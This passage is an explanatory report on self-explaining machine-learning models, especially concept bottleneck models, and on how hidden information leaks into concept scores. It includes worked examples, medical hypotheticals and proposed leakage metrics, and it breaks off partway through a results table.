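# Why self-explaining models in high-risk settings need measured transparency

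## What is a self-explaining model, and why is it recommended for high-risk decisions?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as an X-ray, into an output, such as a diagnosis. Deep neural networks, the most powerful of these models, use millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can follow the arithmetic well enough to say why a particular patient got a particular result. There are two broad ways to get an explanation. One is post-hoc explanation, which means training the model first and then applying a separate method that produces an account of what it did, such as a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. The other is to build a self-explaining model, also called interpretable by design, whose own structure should explain each prediction.

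### Rudin's case

The best-known argument for self-explaining models in medicine, criminal justice and similar fields comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is either too complicated for any human to understand or a trade secret. She objects to post-hoc explanations of such models because they must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, the explanation could replace the model. A user who knows that an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases still cannot tell whether the current case is in the other 10%.

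An explanation can also match a model's outputs almost everywhere and still misdescribe how the model works. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly depend on age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the American data. A second model fitted to imitate their outputs could do well with a rule that uses race, even though the original models didn't use it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool widely used in US courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Heat maps have a different flaw, which is that they show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network did with them. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight nearly the same parts of the same dog photograph.

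The case for self-explaining models would be much weaker if black boxes were far more accurate. Rudin argues that they usually are not, at least on tables of meaningful features such as age or number of past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. Her theoretical reason for expecting more such cases is that finite data usually leave many models with close to the best accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and the larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. She therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report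 how accurate interpretable methods are.

Later measurements support a weaker version of the accuracy claim. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable additive model reached 0.900. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The compact model in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) closed much but not all of the accuracy gap, with 14 to 28 times fewer components than the larger models it was compared with. Interpretable models therefore often lose some accuracy, but the loss is often small. The evidence is still limited, though. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, describes systematic evaluations as scarce.

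The AUC comparison also included predictors rebuilt from the post-hoc explanations alone, which reached 0.895 with SHAP, a popular method that splits a prediction into a share for each feature. This result could be used to argue against Rudin that a user can keep the better black box and lose little of what the additive model would have shown. But the score measures how much of the task the explanations convey, and it can be high even when they misstate the model's reasons, as in Rudin's race example, where an imitation predicts well for reasons the original never used.

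Rudin writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". This is plainly true of the three-rule list, because the explanation and the model are the same object and a judge could run it by hand. Her position is weaker when she extends the claim to neural networks with an interpretable layer, where only part of the computation is readable. She allows for a spectrum between fully transparent models and lightly constrained ones, but how far the argument for rule lists applies along that spectrum is an open question.

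### Three properties to ask for

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) say a good explanation needs explicitness (a person can understand it immediately), faithfulness (the features it ranks as important really are important to the model) and stability (similar inputs get similar explanations).

Their own design starts from the linear model, in which each feature has a fixed weight and the prediction is the sum of weight times feature. They replace the features by a small number of concepts h(x) and let the weights θ(x) depend on the input:

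f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The explanation is the list of concepts with their weights. If a neural network computes the weights without any constraint, they can change sharply from one input to the next. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that the model is then no more interpretable than any other deep network, even though the list looks as readable as a linear model. So they add a penalty during training that pushes the weights to match the model's actual local sensitivity to each concept.

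They also test for faithfulness and stability. For faithfulness, they set one weight at a time to zero, measure how much the probability of the predicted class falls, and correlate these drops with the stated importances. For stability, they search near each input for the point where the explanation changes most relative to the change in the concepts. Adding faint noise to a handwritten digit changed an ordinary network's prediction by at most 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations of that prediction changed considerably. The self-explaining networks were much more stable. The faithfulness test can show that a concept contributes to the sum, but not whether the concept means what its description suggests. They checked that only qualitatively, by looking at examples.

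### The concept bottleneck model

In many medical tasks, doctors already have names for the concepts, so they don't have to be discovered. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds on this. Its main example is grading knee osteoarthritis from 36,369 X-ray data points. Radiologists had graded each knee for overall severity, on a scale that runs from 0 to 3 in this paper, and for ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

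A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept encoder, g, turns the X-ray x into ten concept scores. The task head, f, turns those scores into the severity grade, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The image can affect the grade only through the ten scores, hence the name "bottleneck". Both parts of the knee model are neural networks, so only the scores between them are readable.

For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a bone spur is present, the model's designer must choose whether the head receives a hard or a soft concept. Hard concepts are either 0 or 1, while soft concepts are probabilities, such as 0.83, or other continuous scores.

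The bottleneck lets an expert correct concept scores, which papers usually call intervention. Suppose the encoder gives a high score for a bone spur, but the radiologist recognises an artefact of the image. She replaces the score with the true value, and the head recomputes the grade. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that the same operation lets an expert supply a hint before the model has processed the image. When Koh and colleagues simulated corrections with the radiologists' recorded values, correcting two concepts cut the typical error in the grade (the root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Correction also yields statements such as "without the narrow joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis". These are statements about the model. Swelling could predict arthritis very well without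 causing it, and changing the swelling score would still change the prediction.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the head learns from the true concept values and never sees the encoder's output until the finished model is in use. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from its predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

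total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

where the task loss measures errors in the final answer, the concept loss measures errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary black box that happens to have a narrow layer. As λ grows without limit, joint training turns into sequential training.

| Training | What the head learns from | Error in knee grade | Error in naming bird species |
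|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predicted concepts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predicted concepts, adjusted to help the task | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. It did on a second task, sorting photographs into 200 bird species, but joint training recovered most of the loss. The training methods also differ in how much correcting the concepts improves predictions. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independently trained model had the lowest error, as expected, since its head had learned from true values. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 on the knee task, giving the model the true concepts made its predictions slightly worse. Its ten outputs still had the names of clinical findings, but its head had learned to use scores that no longer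 matched those findings well.

Other self-explaining models use different readable parts. A feature selector picks out part of the input, such as a few words of a review, and bases its prediction on that part. A prototype network compares parts of an image with typical parts of training images, such as a sparrow's throat, and adds up the weighted similarities. An additive model computes a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up. A user can often plot each feature's contribution as a curve.

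### Entropy and mutual information

To ask how much a concept score reveals, one needs a unit for information. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity X whose possible values have probabilities p, it is H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.88 bits, since a guess of "heads" is already better than even, and a two-headed coin has none. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.)

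Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when one learns something else:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and reports the result. The report carries 1 bit of information about the coin if the friend is always right, and 0 bits if the friend answers at random. If the friend is right nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the report carries 0.53 bits.

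In a CBM, the diagnosis corresponds to the coin and a concept score corresponds to the report. If the score carries more information about the diagnosis than the true finding does, researchers call the surplus leakage.

### A hypothesis about the model

Two years after Rudin's article, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) replied in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Their recent example was attention, the weights by which a language model draws on different words. Researchers had treated attention as a built-in explanation until several experiments cast doubt on its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Their worst case is a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a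 risk score. Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot detect unfaithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation.

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) make this demand usable by defining an explanation as a hypothesis about what a part of the model does, together with evidence that it does so. For example, the hypothesis might be that a part produces a U-shaped risk curve over age. The evidence could be a mathematical derivation, or an experiment showing that the curve disappears when the part is removed. They also require a hypothesis and evidence for how the parts combine. They call a model "explained" only once all this work is done, and at most "explainable" before then. Because the evidence concerns only the model, a fully explained model can still be wrong about patients.

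This report examines the same idea for all self-explaining models, namely that a readable structure is a hypothesis about how the model decides and needs to be tested. For the knee model, the hypothesis would be that the score labelled "bone spur" represents bone spurs and that the head uses it that way. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) studied this question in graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and links, and found limitations in both the models and the available measures of faithfulness.

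Assumed transparency is confidence based on a model's design alone, such as concluding that a diagnosis rests on clinical findings because the model's concepts are named after them. Measured transparency is a test result for a particular trained model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states two conditions such a result should meet. The explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens to the output when someone intervenes on the model, and the interventions must produce only states that its training covered. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) presents a model that outputs each feature's contribution directly, and recommends using those contributions for auditing only if someone has validated their fidelity and stability in the deployed configuration.

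Espinosa Zarlenga lists three measures that researchers commonly use as stand-ins for the accuracy and interpretability of CBMs: the accuracy of the final answers, the accuracy of the concepts, and whether the answers improve as an expert corrects more concepts. The knee model with λ at 0.01 shows why the last should be measured separately. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation of a complex model is likely to pass every test, and that it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for the given model, task and kind of input.

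## How can information hide in concepts that look readable?

The score labelled "bone spur" can correctly show whether each patient has a bone spur and still carry other information. A user reads soft scores of 0.12 and 0.37 as "no bone spur", but the task head receives the exact number, and training can give the difference a meaning that no label covers.

### A worked example

Suppose two concepts are independent of each other and each is present in half of all cases. The answer y is 1 if at least one of them is present, so y = c₁ OR c₂. A trained encoder gives concept 1 these scores:

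| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Answer y | Score for concept 1 | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0.1 | 1/4 |
| absent | present | 1 | 0.4 | 1/4 |
| present | absent or present | 1 | 0.9 | 1/2 |

With the usual threshold of 0.5, the scores 0.1 and 0.4 count as "absent" and 0.9 counts as "present", so the encoder is right about concept 1 every time. But this score also determines the answer. A head that outputs 1 whenever the score for concept 1 exceeds 0.25 is always right too, and it doesn't need concept 2.

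The head can give a wrong answer when a user edits a concept score. Suppose only concept 2 is present. The score for concept 1 is 0.4, and the head correctly answers 1. The user checks the image, confirms that concept 1 is absent, and sets its score to 0. Because 0 is below 0.25, the head now wrongly answers 0. If users entered the true value of concept 1 in every case, accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

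Setting the score to 0.1 instead of 0 would not help, because for this head 0.1 means that both concepts are absent. The head has two values for "concept 1 absent", and someone who knows only that concept 1 is absent cannot tell which one to enter. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes the general point that once a score may contain more than its concept, the concept's value no longer determines what the score should be. For models with unbounded scores, the common practice is to enter the 5th percentile of the observed scores for "absent" and the 95th for "present". This convention erases whatever else the score contained.

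The scores in the table are invented, but Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained real networks on the same OR task in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. In a hard model, the scores for concept 1 before rounding were close to 0 or 1, except for a group of uncertain cases around 0.5. In a soft model with λ = 1, the scores also varied with concept 2 and with the answer, although a 0.5 threshold gave essentially the same concept accuracy as in the hard model. With λ = 0.01, the scores for concept 1 were distributed more like the answer than like concept 1.

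### Leakage about the answer and about other concepts

Mutual information separates two problems in the example. The answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits. When concept 1 is truly present, the answer is certain, and when it is absent, the two possible answers are equally likely. Knowing the concept's true value therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so the true value provides 0.31 bits of information about the answer. The score provides all 0.81 bits. The extra 0.5 bits are leakage about the answer, which Parisini and colleagues call concepts-task leakage.

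The score also reveals something about concept 2. The true value of concept 1 carries no information about concept 2, since the two are independent. But whenever concept 1 is absent, its score shows whether concept 2 is present, and this happens in half of all cases, so the score carries 0.5 bits about concept 2. This is interconcept leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the two conditions as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y) for leakage about the answer,

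I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) for leakage about another concept,

where Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is what the model uses to represent it, and Y is the answer.

In the example, the gap between 0.1 and 0.4 produces both kinds, but each can also occur alone. Suppose the encoder also split its 0.9 into 0.8 when concept 2 is absent and 0.95 when it is present. The score would then reveal concept 2 completely, a full bit, but the split would add no information about the answer, which is 1 in both cases. A score can also carry information about the answer that belongs to no named concept.

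### Why training rewards leakage

The concept loss penalises a score that fails to contain its concept, but it doesn't penalise a score for containing other information as well. Almudévar and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the representation of a single concept could encode the entire input and still satisfy this objective. The task loss falls whenever the extra information helps the head.

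The OR example shows why joint training can favour leakage. Suppose the designer never collected labels for concept 2, so the head must rely on the score for concept 1. If an encoder without leakage gives 0.1 whenever concept 1 is absent, the best possible head has an average task loss of 0.5 bits. Raising the score to 0.4 when concept 1 is absent but concept 2 is present can reduce the task loss to almost nothing. The change makes the encoder less confident about concept 1 in a quarter of cases, which adds about 0.15 bits to the average concept loss (measured as cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no concepts). Because training minimises task loss plus λ times concept loss, the leak lowers the total for any λ below about 3.4.

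A subtler leak would be penalized even less. If the encoder used 0.11 instead of 0.4, the extra concept loss would be 0.004 bits, and λ would have to exceed 120 for the penalty to outweigh the leak's benefit. The head would have to distinguish 0.10 from 0.11, but neural networks can learn very steep functions.

Interconcept leakage helps the model less directly. Parisini and colleagues suggest that it may correct errors. If the encoder often gets concept 2 wrong, the head can still get information about that concept from traces of it in other scores.

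They name four common causes of leakage, assuming the encoder can learn the concepts, and their measurements support all four. One is weak concept supervision, meaning a small λ. As the calculation above shows, a small λ puts only a small penalty on distorted concept scores. The knee model from Koh and colleagues, with λ at 0.01, is an early case.

Information can also hide when a representation has more room than the concept needs. A yes-or-no concept that is present half the time has 1 bit of entropy. The three scores in the example, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, have 1.5 bits, and a continuous score can hold far more. Many models pass on logits, the unbounded numbers a network computes before converting them to probabilities. Logits widen the gap between probabilities that look alike, such as 0.98 and 0.998, whose logits are about 3.9 and 6.2.

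Soft scores can legitimately express doubt. A blurred X-ray, for example, may deserve a 0.4 for bone spurs. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, notes that hard models often lose accuracy because rounding discards the information in the probabilities. But a 0.4 from doubt and a 0.4 from leakage look identical to a user, who will naturally read both as doubt.

An incomplete concept set is probably the hardest cause of leakage to avoid. If the named concepts are not enough to determine the answer, a bottleneck that passes on only those concepts loses accuracy, so training will encode the missing information in the existing concept scores. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that CBMs implicitly assume the input adds nothing about the answer once the concepts are known. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real datasets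 usually violate this assumption, since labelling concepts is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need.

Finally, the head may be too simple for the task. Designers often choose a linear head, which compares a weighted total of the scores with a threshold, because people can read its weights. Such a head can compute OR from the true concepts. It cannot compute "exactly one of the two is present", because each concept on its own would have to push the total above the threshold while both together would have to leave it below. The encoder can get around this by bending the scores:

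| Case | Score 1 | Score 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither present | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Only concept 1 present | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Only concept 2 present | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Both present | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A head that outputs "yes" when the total exceeds 1.25 is always right, and every score is still on the correct side of 0.5. The encoder has done the part of the reasoning that the head could not do. A simple head can therefore make a model look more transparent while moving the hard part of the decision into the encoder, where nobody can read it.

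### The first studies

Two groups documented the problem within a year of the original CBM paper. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) went back to the knee X-rays and trained models with only one of the ten clinical findings in the bottleneck. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted the severity grade from the radiologists' true value for the same finding. If the bottleneck worked, the model should have done no better than the oracle.

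The jointly trained models did much better than the oracle. Their typical error in the grade ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the finding, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle. In the most extreme case, predicting the grade from the true value of one finding gave an error of 0.80, while using the joint model's score for that finding gave 0.44, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten findings. That score must have contained a good deal of information about the severity of the arthritis besides the finding it was named after.

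Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training. Sequential and independent training don't use the answer to train the encoder, so they don't reward it for encoding the answer. The researchers judged that models trained in these ways performed about as well as the oracle. But their results leave some room for doubt, because the sequential models beat the oracle on nine of the ten findings, by 0.02 to 0.09, and tied on the tenth.

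They also used heat maps to see which pixels in the bird photographs the concept scores depended on. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. This evidence is weaker because the researchers suspected that heat-map methods might not suit bottleneck models. The independently trained model produced similar maps, so pressure from the task can't be the whole explanation. In the bird data, every training image of a species has the same concept labels, so an encoder can predict the wing pattern from anything that identifies the species.

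A month later, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage does not require joint training. In one experiment, a model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were false for every image and their true values carried no information. The researchers first trained the encoder without the task, then trained a head on its scores. The head reached 69% accuracy, rather than the 50% expected from the concepts' true values alone.

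A concept probability depends on how far an input lies from the encoder's boundary between "yes" and "no", so it preserves part of the layout of the data even when every input is on the same side. In the digit experiment, the two scores correlated at −0.72 and −0.67 with the main direction of variation among the images, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The scores carried this information because they were continuous numbers, without any pressure from the task, and the head used it.

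Mahinpei and colleagues found the same gap in other settings:

| Task | Training | Result from true concepts | Result from soft scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit; concepts never present | Sequential | 50% (expected) | 69% |
| Two-feature toy data; three exclusive concepts | Sequential | 74.5% | 95.9% |
| Odd or even digit; 100 random concepts | Sequential | 78.3% | 92.4% |
| "At least two of three"; one concept missing | Joint | AUC 0.875 | AUC 0.999 |

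In the toy data, a network that used the two features directly reached 99.3% accuracy, so the encoder had mostly turned them into a slightly harder version of the same problem and labeled the result with concept names. The amount of leakage also depended on engineering details. Restricting the encoder's outputs to the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%, although neither the concepts nor the task had changed.

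The random concepts had no human meaning. Each one randomly divided the space of possible images into a "true" side and a "false" side. Even their hard values predicted odd or even quite well. Makonnen and colleagues cite this as evidence that hard concepts also leak, though less. It is not leakage by the definition used here, because the concepts' true values contain the information. It is still a warning that a large enough set of concepts can predict an answer without explaining it in any meaningful way.

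The last row of the table comes closest to clinical practice. Three independent yes-or-no concepts determined the answer, which was positive if at least two of them were present, but the model had only two in its bottleneck. When those two disagree, the third decides, so their true values alone allow at most 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no information. Including all three concepts in the bottleneck reduced the problem, but each score still predicted the other two with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67. Adding a spare, unlabelled slot for the missing concept did not reliably help, because the slot often failed to capture it.

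*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a later workshop-style paper, supports the same conclusion. On data with deliberately uninformative concepts, soft scores gave high accuracy, but replacing them with hard values brought accuracy back down to about 50%.

Suppose a model's predicted probability of tremor is an excellent predictor of Parkinson's disease. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that tremor and Parkinson's go together in the data, because the useful part of the score may have nothing to do with tremor.

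### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept a whole vector of numbers instead of one score. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced the design to recover the accuracy that ordinary CBMs lose when the concept set is incomplete. For each concept it works as follows:

1. From the input, the network computes two vectors, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent".
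2. A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs a probability p that the concept is present. This is the number a user sees.
3. The network mixes the vectors in proportion to that probability: c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.
4. The task head receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts and computes the answer.

The user corrects a concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects c⁺ or c⁻. The designers also made these corrections at random during training, typically with a 25% probability per concept, so that the head would learn to respond to them.

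The gap between what the user sees and what the head uses is much wider here than in an ordinary CBM. The concept loss applies only to p, while the head uses the two vectors, which the network computes anew from each input. In the OR example, p for concept 1 could be exactly 0 whenever concept 1 is absent, rather than a suspicious 0.4, while c⁻ still had one component that is 0 when concept 2 is absent and 1 when it is present. A user who confirmed "concept 1 absent" would select the same c⁻ that the model was already using, so the answer would stay correct, but c⁻ would still leak information about concept 2.

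The designers of CEMs intended the extra capacity. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tracked mutual information during training and found that CEMs kept accumulating information about the input in their concept vectors, while models with one score per concept tended to discard it. They presented this as the reason CEMs are accurate, and argued that the information still flows through the concepts because each vector has a concept label. Parisini and colleagues reply that the label reveals little about what the vector contains. On the bird task, a CEM's accuracy stays essentially the same when the designers remove up to 90% of the concepts, which they note would be odd if the model relied on the concepts for its predictions. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the CEM's leakage scores were about twice as high as the ordinary CBM's, based on one training run of each model.

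Random corrections during training are another way for information to hide in concepts. A correction always selects the vector that matches the concept's true value, so training rewards the network for putting more information about the answer in that vector than in the other one. Entering the right value can then improve the prediction partly because the selected vector contains more information about the answer, regardless of what the concept means. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it on two of the five datasets they tested.

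### A biopsy that reveals more than its concepts

Parisini and colleagues use a hypothetical medical case to show why this matters. A model recommends treatment for cancer patients based on a biopsy, a small sample of tumour tissue. Its concepts are features that pathologists routinely record from biopsies, such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the cells look under the microscope. But the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread to other parts of the body, which none of these concepts describes.

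If the tissue images contain any statistical trace of metastasis, the model can lower its training loss by passing that trace to the head, which receives only the concept scores. Two patients with the same low grade might then receive scores of 0.1 and 0.4 for "high grade", with the higher score going to the patient whose cancer has probably spread. The model could recommend the right treatment for both.

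A clinician who reviews the second patient sees a low-grade tumour, a slightly uncertain score and a recommendation for aggressive treatment. She can check the grade under the microscope, but that doesn't reveal the real reason for the recommendation. She might reject good advice because the visible findings don't support it, or accept it and conclude that borderline grades call for aggressive treatment.

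Correcting the score is riskier still. If she enters the true value, "not high grade", she also removes the information about metastasis that the score carried, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to tumour grade. In the OR example, a user could at least inspect concept 2 and enter its value, which would help if the head used it. Here the model has no named concept for metastasis, so a clinician who knows from a body scan that the cancer has spread cannot enter that information.

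## How can leaked information be measured?

A model can leak heavily and still have perfect accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft CBMs on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of an object in a coloured room. Six yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the object is small, determine which of 12 classes a picture belongs to. Both models predicted every concept and class correctly. They then replaced the models' predicted values for all six concepts with the true values. One model still classified every picture correctly, but the other was right only about a third of the time.

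The two models differed only in λ, the weight of the concept loss, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The researchers found similar pairs on two other artificial datasets:

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Accuracy lost when all concepts are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
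| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

In the TabularToy pair, the model that failed under correction was slightly more accurate on both counts beforehand.

As the OR example in the previous section showed, concept accuracy misses differences between scores on the same side of 0.5. AUC is a finer measure because it uses the order of the scores, but the leaking concept in that example also has a perfect AUC, since every score for "present" is higher than every score for "absent".

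### The correction score

Parisini and colleagues turn the correction test into a number:

correction score = (accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts) − (accuracy of the model with all its concepts corrected)

The first term is the highest accuracy this type of head can reach with the true concepts. In the OR example, it is 100%. The leaky head, which uses only the score for concept 1, reaches 75% when the true value replaces that score, so the correction score is 0.25.

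The correction score uses a separately trained head as its baseline, rather than the model's own accuracy before correction. This matters when the head is too simple for the task. For example, the linear head that had to recognise "exactly one of the two concepts is present" did so using distorted scores. If the four cases are equally common, replacing these scores with the true values lowers its accuracy from 100% to 25%. No linear head can get more than 75% from the true values, so the correction score is 0.50, not 0.75. The other 25 points of the drop come from the head's simplicity.

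A high correction score is strong evidence of leakage. The true concepts contain enough information for a head of this type to do better, so the model's head must have learned to use something else in the scores. Parisini and colleagues conclude that whenever a CBM does badly under correction, leakage has occurred. (In principle a head could also fail because it never encountered exact zeros and ones in training. But if the scores carried nothing except their concepts, the head would have had little reason to learn a rule that breaks at those values.)

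A model can leak information even when its correction score is low. For instance, the leaky encoder from the OR example can be paired with a head that answers 1 if the score for concept 1 exceeds 0.25 or the score for concept 2 exceeds 0.5. This head is always right, before and after correction, so the correction score is 0, but the score for concept 1 still reveals the answer completely.

The correction score also describes the model only after someone has corrected every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues found in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that a model can look safe in that state and still get worse when a user corrects only some concepts. And because the score is a single number for the whole model, a designer can't use it to find out which concept leaks.

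### Two scores based on information

Parisini and colleagues therefore propose measuring the extra information directly. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Y)/H(Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)/H(Y))

where Cᵢ is the true value of the concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's score for it, and Y is the answer. Dividing by the entropy of the answer puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

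In the OR example, the true value of concept 1 provides 0.311 of the answer's 0.811 bits, a share of 0.38. The learned score provides all 0.811 bits, a share of 1.00. CTL for concept 1 is the difference, about 0.62.

The second measure, the interconcept leakage score (ICL), compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the two true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

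The true concepts in the example are independent, so the second term is 0. If the score for concept 2 is clean, it has an entropy of 1 bit. The two scores then share 0.5 bits of information, and the score for concept 1 has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so ICL is 0.5/√1.5, or about 0.41.

The values for a whole model are averages over concepts (for CTL) or pairs of concepts (for ICL), so they can hide severe leakage in a single concept or pair. The example model has an average CTL of 0.31 when its score for concept 2 is clean, even though the score for concept 1 gives away everything. Real models also leak unevenly. In the dSprites pair above, the fourth concept leaked about equally in both models, while other concepts leaked much more in one than in the other. Parisini and colleagues suggest using the values for single concepts to warn which ones are risky to correct.

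Both scores depend only on the encoder. The two heads in the OR example have correction scores of 0.25 and 0, but CTL is 0.62 for both because they share an encoder. CTL therefore measures how much extra information is available to the head, whereas the correction score measures how much worse the head performs without it.

The formulas use max(0, …) because a badly learned concept can carry less information than the true one, which is a different problem from leakage. But this also means that a shortage can cancel a surplus. Suppose the score labelled "concept 1" contained only concept 2. By symmetry, it would provide as much information about the OR answer as concept 1 should, so its CTL would be 0. Its concept accuracy of 50% would reveal the mistake, so it helps to read the leakage scores together with concept accuracy.

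### Estimating information from data

In the OR example, anyone can count how often each score occurs. A real encoder gives almost every patient a different score, so counting doesn't work. Parisini and colleagues use a standard method, the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which relies on distances between neighbouring cases. For two concept scores it works like this:

1. Plot each of the N cases as a point, with one score on each axis.
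2. For each point, find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour. Parisini and colleagues use k = 3.
3. Count how many other points lie within that distance along the first axis alone (n₁) and along the second axis alone (n₂).
4. Estimate the mutual information as ψ(k) + ψ(N) − the average of [ψ(n₁ + 1) + ψ(n₂ + 1)], where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a natural logarithm.

If the two scores are closely related, patients with similar values of one also have similar values of the other, so the counts stay small and the estimate is high. If the scores are unrelated, many patients who are close on one score are far apart on the other, so the counts are large and the estimate falls towards zero.

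These estimates contain random error, so Parisini and colleagues repeat them and set a cautious rule for comparing two models. Model A leaks more than model B if both CTL and ICL are clearly higher in A, or if one is clearly higher and the other is statistically indistinguishable. If CTL is higher in one model and ICL in the other, the rule does not rank them.

### Do the scores predict what happens under correction?

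To validate the scores, Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit CBMs with many values of λ and checked whether models with higher leakage scores also had worse correction scores. They used two real datasets, CUB and HAM10K. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes. HAM10K contains 6,498 images of skin lesions, which the model classifies as benign or malignant using 18 visual features. The researchers also used two versions of each of the three artificial datasets, one with weakly related or unrelated concepts and one with strongly related concepts.

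The table gives each measure's correlation with the correction score, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. The last column is for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS).

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| dSprites, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
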